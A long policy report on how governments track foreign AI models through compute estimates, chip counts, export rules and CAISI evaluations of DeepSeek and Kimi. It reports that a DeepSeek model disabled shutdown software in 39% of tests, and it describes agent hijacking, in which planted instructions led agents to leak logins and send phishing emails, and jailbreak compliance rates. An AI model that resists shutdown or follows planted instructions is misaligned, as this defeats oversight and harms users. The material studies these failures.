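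The top-ten condition is the broadest, since the ranking could be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety or how often people use the model. The draft also does not say whose rankings count. A Chinese model's ninth place in Arena's ranking for building web pages might meet the condition. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.

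Under China's proposed export controls, foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence, according to RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026). Putting a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simplified procedure.

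The licences are only a proposal, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. They must register before selling a technology abroad, licensing it to a foreigner or letting a foreign owner take control of it. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology and what the recipient will use it for. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk believes Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license, and that no earlier revision of the list had a step like this. A month later, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) found that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register.

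### What the two systems miss

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 trillion parameters, and at first uses it only to write its own software. It has no reason to tell anyone, because the European rules and the Chinese filing system mostly exclude models used only inside a company. If it then offers the model as a chatbot in China, the CAC will learn about it and assess its answers. If it sells access in Europe, it will have to publish a summary of its training data, but it won't have to notify the Commission, because the model is below the threshold. If it licenses the weights to a firm in Singapore, it will have to register the deal with the Chinese commerce ministry. None of these authorities would necessarily learn how good the model is at hacking.

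The European system has another gap, because American companies can keep their strongest models out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Commission can demand information about models on its market, but it can't make companies enter it. If the duties become too burdensome, officials may know less about the most capable models.

Stricter Chinese controls could also make it harder for people outside China to study Chinese models. American and British testers have learned a lot about these models by downloading them. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that Beijing might decide that models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos were too dangerous to release openly. Fewer criminals would then have such models, but foreign governments could test them only through the developer's service and with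 the developer's permission.

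## DeepSeek in January 2025: estimating a foreign developer's resources from outside

In December 2024 no Western government could make DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, explain how it trained its models. The EU's duties on developers would not take effect for another eight months, and a pending US reporting rule would not have applied to a Chinese company training in China. But DeepSeek published enough about one model, V3, for outsiders to estimate its training compute to within a factor of about two. They knew far less about how many chips the company had, which would have been a better guide to what it could build next.

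### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024 and let anyone download the weights. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model was comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doing better on coding competition problems but worse on factual questions in English.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. It had made the model by using reinforcement learning to train V3's base model to reason at length before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes R1 as on par with OpenAI's o1 in reasoning and much cheaper to train. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier. Unlike o1, R1 was free to download.

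### Who was surprised

Since October 2022 the United States had tried to slow Chinese AI by barring exports of the most advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could legally sell in China until the US government banned that chip too in October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

The thresholds American officials chose are the best public evidence of what they expected. Biden's 2023 order asked for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 13 January 2025, more than two weeks after V3 came out, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which used the same number to decide which models to control (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Officials had presumably drafted most of the rule before they could read DeepSeek's paper, but they were planning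 for models that needed about 30 times as much compute as V3.

Investors were surprised. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value, and Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. But DeepSeek had published V3's low training cost in a paper a month before. Investors seem to have missed or disbelieved the paper until R1 made DeepSeek's chatbot popular.

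Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that week that V3 was roughly where the long fall in training costs should have led people to expect. Amodei was writing about a competitor and wanted stricter export controls, but the numbers support him. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and came out 21 months, or 1.75 years, before V3. Even at the slowest rate, a model as good as GPT-4 should by then have needed only

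2 × 10^25 ÷ 3^1.75 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

V3 used about that much and was better than the original GPT-4. Anyone following the trend could therefore have predicted that some company would do this by the end of 2024, though not that the company would be Chinese. The intelligence agencies' predictions are not public.

### Estimating V3's training compute

Analysts usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

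training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with the others in a long text.

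V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. So its training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The chips provide a second estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 10^10 seconds of work by a single chip. An H800 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of a chip's maximum, a share that engineers call utilisation. At 35%, the total is

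10^10 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

| Method | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 30% of the 16-bit maximum | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 50% of the 16-bit maximum | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 35% of the 8-bit maximum | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Parameters and tokens, done wrongly | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |

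The fourth row is there because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast. If the first row is right, DeepSeek achieved only about 17% of that higher maximum speed. The last row shows the estimate an analyst could make knowing a secret model's size but not its design. For V3, that estimate would be 18 times too high and well above the European threshold.

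Done correctly, the estimate is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a thirtieth of the former American one. Only a large error would put V3 over either threshold. Anyone who downloads V3 can check its parameter count, so the main figure DeepSeek could have misreported is the number of training tokens. To reach 10^25 operations, it would have had to train V3 on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it reported.

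The two methods agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek reported both the token count and the chip-hours. A company that wanted to hide part of its training could have adjusted both. Neither figure includes the compute that went into other models V3 learned from, such as one of the R1 models, which DeepSeek says it used to teach V3 to reason.

Epoch AI keeps a large public collection of models with estimates of this kind and uses it to project how many models will exceed various thresholds. Its 80% ranges for these projections allow for uncertainty about future chip prices, the length of training runs and how developers will divide their compute among models. It also warns that its counts will probably be too low for thresholds far below the frontier, since developers often publish little about smaller models. V3 was below both thresholds but was unusually well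 documented.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure that alarmed investors is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

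DeepSeek says in the same paper that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries, R1's reinforcement learning, and the cost of buying chips rather than renting them. At $30,000 each, for example, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, not counting the building to house them.

V3's final training run would cost roughly $5.6 million for a company that already knew exactly what to do and could rent the chips. The figure is useful for estimating how soon others could copy V3. But it makes no sense to compare it with the billions of dollars that an American company spends in a year on research, staff and data centres, as many people did in January 2025.

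The paper also shows that DeepSeek had at least 2,048 H800s for about two months. Some analysts at the time thought the company had access to around 50,000 chips of that generation, about 25 times as many, and the paper is consistent with either number.

### Counting chips

Analysts estimate how many chips a company or country has by starting with chipmakers' production and sales figures. They subtract the chips they can trace to known buyers and try to work out where the rest went. This works best for large American buyers, which mention their purchases in company accounts, and badly for smuggled chips, because the records show a buyer in some other country. Estimates of how many advanced chips smugglers brought into China in 2024 range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

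Some individual cases become public. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, is suspected of illegally diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports the recent discovery of Nvidia's B300, a chip much newer than the H800, in a data centre that China Telecom was using. These discoveries show that chips get through, but investigators find only some of the chips, so the known cases are a poor basis for estimating a total.

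ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so an error of a factor of two in the estimate changes the expected lead by about three months. The expected lead would be about 10 months if Chinese developers have twice as much compute as IFP thinks, and about 16 if they have half as much. The actual gap is smaller than any of these, which IFP explains partly by distillation.

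A government can tolerate an error of three months either way when it plans spending on defences, but not when it needs to know whether a particular company will have a dangerous model by spring.

### Looking for data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings and the cooling equipment on or beside them. Construction permits and applications for grid connections or backup generators often include the site's expected electricity use. Epoch AI combines such evidence in its database of large data centres. It has found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre. At that rate the record more than triples in a year, so an annual survey would soon be badly out of date.

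Estimating the number of chips at a site from its electricity use takes some guesswork. Suppose permits show that a site will draw 100 megawatts, and that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. The site then has enough power for about 70,000 chips. If the true figure per chip is anywhere between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, the site could support from 50,000 to 83,000, and the operator may not have filled the building yet. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so an analyst also has to find out which kind the site uses.

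At 35% of their maximum speed, 70,000 H100s could have trained V3 in about 37 hours, and could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about 47 days. Watching sites of this size is therefore a reasonable way to notice who could do very large training runs. It would not have revealed V3, because DeepSeek's 2,048 chips needed only about 3 megawatts, which part of an ordinary data centre can supply. Outsiders also have fewer permits and company filings to consult in China than in Texas.

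Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced American developers, including the AI labs at Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a new site may have nothing to do with frontier models.

### Tracing rented chips

Renting chips abroad leaves less evidence than smuggling them, because a Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia without importing anything. For years this was mostly legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS, the export-control agency, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have required only American providers to report some of these deals, and it never took effect.

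In May 2025 BIS told chip suppliers to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for companies headquartered in China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS treated such work as a warning sign of possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS didn't set a limit on ordinary commercial rentals.

The limit came on 16 November 2026, in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main condition. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the site will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get the number of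 units for a chip, BIS multiplies its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore

12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives 330, but that figure is for newer Nvidia chips that are more than twice as fast.

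If DeepSeek had rented its 2,048 chips abroad, it would have been well over this limit. With 750 chips, it could have trained V3 in about five months instead of two. A training run of 10^26 operations would have taken more than 12 years on the same 750 chips. The limit would therefore make it very difficult to rent enough chips for the largest training runs, but a patient developer could still build a model like V3.

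Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes two provisions against evasion. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips among connected sites. The limit also covers a foreign firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, or until about 17 February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned.

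BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is mainly meant to stop these rentals, but it should also produce some information. Suppliers must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre refuses to say, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences in any case, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from these licences but must report every month.

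Officials will see the licence applications and the monthly reports. Much of the rest will stay in companies' files unless BIS asks for it. Even then, officials may learn who rented how many chips but not what the chips were used for, which they would have learned under the 2024 cloud rule. The new rule also exempts chips used for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, and it is hard to see how BIS could verify that use from customer lists.

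The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS seems to claim much the same power in the new rule without the bill. China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and threatened to respond.

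Private companies and other governments have also started to act. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which would still leave nearly half of a large site for Chinese customers. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These two figures would be especially useful together. If an operator declared 10,000 H100s but drew 30 megawatts, enough for about 21,000, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

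### The evidence that outside estimates were too high

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their methods against a developer's own records. Kaplan wrote that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates were typically too high. Anthropic confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

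Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, explained in the same discussion how one of them had probably gone wrong. Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov's new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. Putting both guesses into the formula gives

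6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 0.7 × 10^26.

Neither pair of assumptions is unreasonable, but the results differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, because the company does not publish the size, but anyone could count V3's parameters. Outside estimates of closed models, which include most of the strongest ones, should therefore have much wider error ranges than estimates of open models.

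Anthropic did not publish figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, the threshold still identifies the strongest models, at least for now.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models to regulate, but that threshold may soon miss some frontier developers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, says Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even if nobody limited its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25.

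A lower compute threshold would cover more of the important models, but also many unimportant ones. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator could not examine that many closely, and the rule would still miss DeepSeek's V3. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would shorten the list but exclude the kind of small foreign company that surprised many observers in January 2025.

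### What compute tracking can still show

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company needs it to try out ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, and a single training run may use only a small part of the company's total. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure likewise leaves out the experiments that made the final run so cheap. Governments should therefore focus more on how many chips a company can use in total than on the size of its largest run. That total is also what sales records, satellite images and rental rules measure best, however roughly.

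backslashN worries about a different use of compute tracking. Some proposals for an international agreement to slow AI rely on inspectors monitoring every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model needs less compute than people thought, a secret project could use a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods have since cut that by a factor of three, a newcomer would still need 10^26 to match it. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 would take four and a half years over that.

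But the cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling, and CNAS projected that it would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. If the compute required fell at the same rate, then in two years the job that would now take DeepSeek's old cluster four and a half years would take it a little over three months. Anyone enforcing an agreement that relied on finding clusters would have to look for smaller ones every year, and a government using chip counts to estimate how much time it has would have to keep revising its estimate.

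Compute estimates can also help rule out secret training runs. In January 2025 an official could have worked out from a public paper that DeepSeek had probably not done a secret run of 10^26 operations on the cluster it described, since training V3 alone had occupied that cluster for two months. Compute estimates could not show whether R1 would help someone break into a computer network. That required testing by organizations such as CAISI, which examined DeepSeek's models later that year.

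## The first US evaluations of Chinese models and the search for where they are used

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 alarmed investors. The evaluation covered how good the models were at hacking, how easily users could get around their safeguards, and how they answered questions about Chinese politics. CAISI also tried to measure how widely people were using the models, which was much harder. A year later, two committees of Congress were still asking companies about this one at a time.

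### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, a successor to V3. The American models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three from OpenAI: GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

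*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service. DeepSeek therefore could not see the private questions or change the models during the tests. But the results cover only the downloadable weights, not DeepSeek's own app, where the company can add filters and users' messages go to servers in China.

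### Ability and cost

These are the percentages of tasks solved on eight of the benchmarks. The last column is for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model that CAISI tested two months later.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
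| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
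| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. The gap was tiny on the multi-subject exam questions and very large on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the best American model solved about 22% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 12 percentage points.

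DeepSeek does better against the other American models. V3.1 outscored Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and gpt-oss on six. The other two, where gpt-oss did better, tested hacking. So in September 2025, a criminal who wanted a free model for attacking computers might have been better off with the American one, at least if its safeguards were not an obstacle.

DeepSeek's scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified more than doubled between R1, released in January, and V3.1, released before the end of September. For anyone estimating how much time there is to prepare, that progress is more worrying than DeepSeek's position behind GPT-5.

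CAISI compared models by the cost of completing a task, because a model with a low price per token may need more tokens or more attempts. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, across 13 benchmarks, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, objected that CAISI had used API prices, although DeepSeek's users can run the models on their own computers. Those users would still have to pay for chips and electricity, so they might not save money.

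The finding on cost was soon out of date. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST reported that the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

### Hijacked agents, jailbreaks and political answers

In agent hijacking, as NIST explains, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, websites or code that an AI agent reads, to make the agent do something harmful. CAISI tested this in a simulated environment and found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malicious software or gave away login details. In one test that Ticong describes, DeepSeek agents tried to send out two-step login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American ones.

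Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. According to CNAS in Just Security (2026), an online forum on law and policy, one of the DeepSeek models refused none of CAISI's requests for help with computer crime, including taking over webcams and running romance scams.

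The hijacking result matters to any company that lets a model read its email, because the company would be the victim. The jailbreaking result matters most to a company that runs a public chatbot, where a malicious customer can only type prompts. It matters less when a skilled criminal has downloaded the model, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI (2026) acknowledged in its later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. People who run gpt-oss themselves can get around its safeguards too.

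CAISI tested political content with 190 sensitive questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The testers counted how often an answer repeated inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The announcement said that DeepSeek models did this four times as often as American ones. Ticong gives the rates for V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The factor of four fits the answers in Chinese, but in English V3.1's rate was only about double that of the American models.

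CAISI ran the weights itself, so the bias must come from the model rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website. The result is unsurprising because China's filing rules require public chatbots to respect "core socialist values".

### The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The average gain over the eight tests in the table is about four percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from mathematics, science and CVE-Bench, with the CVE-Bench score rising by 14 points. The two models tied on Cybench.

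Officials still learned from the release that a second Chinese company could now match or beat DeepSeek. A government that had watched only DeepSeek after January 2025 would have missed the strongest Chinese model of that November.

CAISI repeated the political test with more questions and in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as that for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because CAISI had changed the questions, these percentages can't be compared with the September ones. An English-only test would have missed most of the agreement found in Chinese, though the English figure is more relevant to an American company with English-speaking customers.

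Few people downloaded the model at first. In its first month on Hugging Face, it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss had in their first months. So gpt-oss had at least twice as many as R1, the model that had caused the alarm.

### Objections to the evaluations

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Eric Hartford, is the most detailed attack on the DeepSeek evaluation. Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of models without the usual refusals, and so has a personal interest in the reputation of open models. Hartford accuses CAISI of confusing three situations: using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights on one's own computers, which doesn't require sending data anywhere; and renting the model from an American hosting company, where privacy depends on that company. CAISI counted downloads as evidence of adoption while warning about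 national security, but reported no spyware or other malicious code in the weights.

This criticism of the announcement is fair, but it doesn't apply to the tests. Hijacking is dangerous even on a computer that sends nothing to DeepSeek, because the planted instructions come from a third party.

Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's, and so could not tell whether weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models or common to open models in general. The complaint is partly wrong, since the comparison included gpt-oss, but one American open model is a small sample. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI also left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. The American models might have looked worse if Grok had been included. CAISI did not test any of the models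 for bias in favour of official American positions.

Hartford also complains that outsiders cannot check results from private benchmarks. That is true, but keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training on them. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the public tests, and many of the large differences in ability appear there.

The framing was plainly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) quoted the report's description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". Lutnick's first claim fits the hacking scores but not the scores on exam questions. His second is a policy opinion that benchmarks can't establish. CAISI's later work offers some reassurance that politics did not determine the results, since a body set on discrediting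 DeepSeek would be unlikely to report that V4 was cheap. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4 and reproduced the company's own score on a science test to make sure it was running the model properly.

Testing a developer's own service requires a different approach. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes how Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the company's public API in October 2026. Fangcun found stronger safety controls than in earlier V4 models. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, or 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These results apply to DeepSeek's paying customers. CAISI's method is better suited to people who download the weights, because they get the model without any filters DeepSeek runs on its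 servers.

### Counting the users

CAISI's mandate includes tracking the adoption of foreign models, partly for commercial reasons. The DeepSeek report warned that Chinese models were "cutting into U.S. developers' historic global lead", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source, Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Adoption also matters for security, because officials cannot warn a vulnerable model's users without knowing who they are.

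Downloads are the easiest measure of use to collect. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. But DeepSeek released R1 that same month, so the growth started from a low base. Download counts also don't show how much a model is used, since a student who tries it once and a bank that copies it to a thousand machines can each add one download. A low count can therefore be misleading. Kimi K2 Thinking had few downloads when it launched, but four months later the American company Anysphere released a coding model built on its successor, Kimi K2.5.

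Another method is to count the modified versions of a model that people upload. According to MEXC, by the time of CAISI's 2025 report, Hugging Face had more models based on Alibaba's Qwen than on the models of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. *Two Loops* (March 2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Qwen still had the largest family of modified versions. This count measures developers' interest better than downloads do, but it omits versions that companies keep private.

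The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places there by weekly tokens. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put the Chinese share of American companies' tokens at roughly 60%, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reported that in August 60% of American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Most of 60% could be anything above 30%, so the Chinese share in Uren's figure may be much lower than in eWeek's.

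Neither figure measures the Chinese share of the American market, and either could overstate or understate it. A company that uses only ChatGPT or Claude has no need for OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more open than most to cheap alternatives. But OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run on their own computers.

Tokens also exaggerate the money involved. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Suppose the average American token on OpenRouter costs ten times as much as a Chinese one, and Chinese models handle 60% of the tokens. Their share of spending is then

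0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 10) ≈ 13%.

The 13% figure would be better for a government worried about American companies' income, and the 60% figure for one worried about how much software depends on Chinese models.

### The House investigation

In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to two companies that use Chinese models. These were Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the chairmen requested information on the companies' choice of Chinese models and their contacts with the developers, and asked the employees involved to attend a briefing. DoorDash, the food delivery company, became the third case. The Homeland Security Committee published the joint report on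 20 November.

The committees read written answers and the companies' internal test records. They also received classified briefings, spoke to AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies, businesses and academics. This is good evidence about why three companies use Chinese models, but it can't establish how many others do, because the committees did not survey American businesses and began with companies already known to use the models.

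| Company | Use of Chinese models | Position or precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen in customer service | Finds open models more flexible than closed ones |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base of its Composer 2 coding model | Plans to explore phasing Chinese models out |
| DoorDash | Several families of Chinese models | Treats their outputs as untrusted and checks the model files |

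All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, but Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* gives "geopolitical risk" as the reason for Anysphere's plan to move away from Chinese models. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and develops its own Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to stop using Kimi.

The committees concluded that use of Chinese models was already wide but hard to track. Both conclusions seem right, though the difficulty of tracking use limits how confident anyone can be that it is wide. The report is weaker on security. It says that risks are rising and that ordinary tests may miss them, which Uren calls "handwavy" because it could be true of any AI system. CAISI's hijacking results are much more specific evidence of danger to a company. The House report's classified annex may contain better evidence, but outsiders cannot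 assess it.

### Why a renamed model is hard to trace

A company can download Kimi, train it further on its own data and sell access to it under a new name. Its customers see only the new name. If one of them builds the model into its own product, that product's customers are two steps away from Moonshot AI. After the first download, none of this has to pass through OpenRouter or appear on Hugging Face.

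In March 2026, Anysphere presented Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, as a cheap rival to the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. It disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a Chinese model. Until then, a business using Cursor could honestly have told an inspector that it used no Chinese AI.

The committees compare the situation with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A derived model is harder to find than a radio on a mast because it has no label, and replacing it can take months.

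The comparison has limits. Once a company has the weights, the Chinese developer doesn't need to maintain that copy or have access to it. Further training can also change a model's behaviour, so CAISI's results for the original may not hold for models built from it. Anysphere might have made Kimi safer or less safe, and the only way to find out is to test Composer 2.

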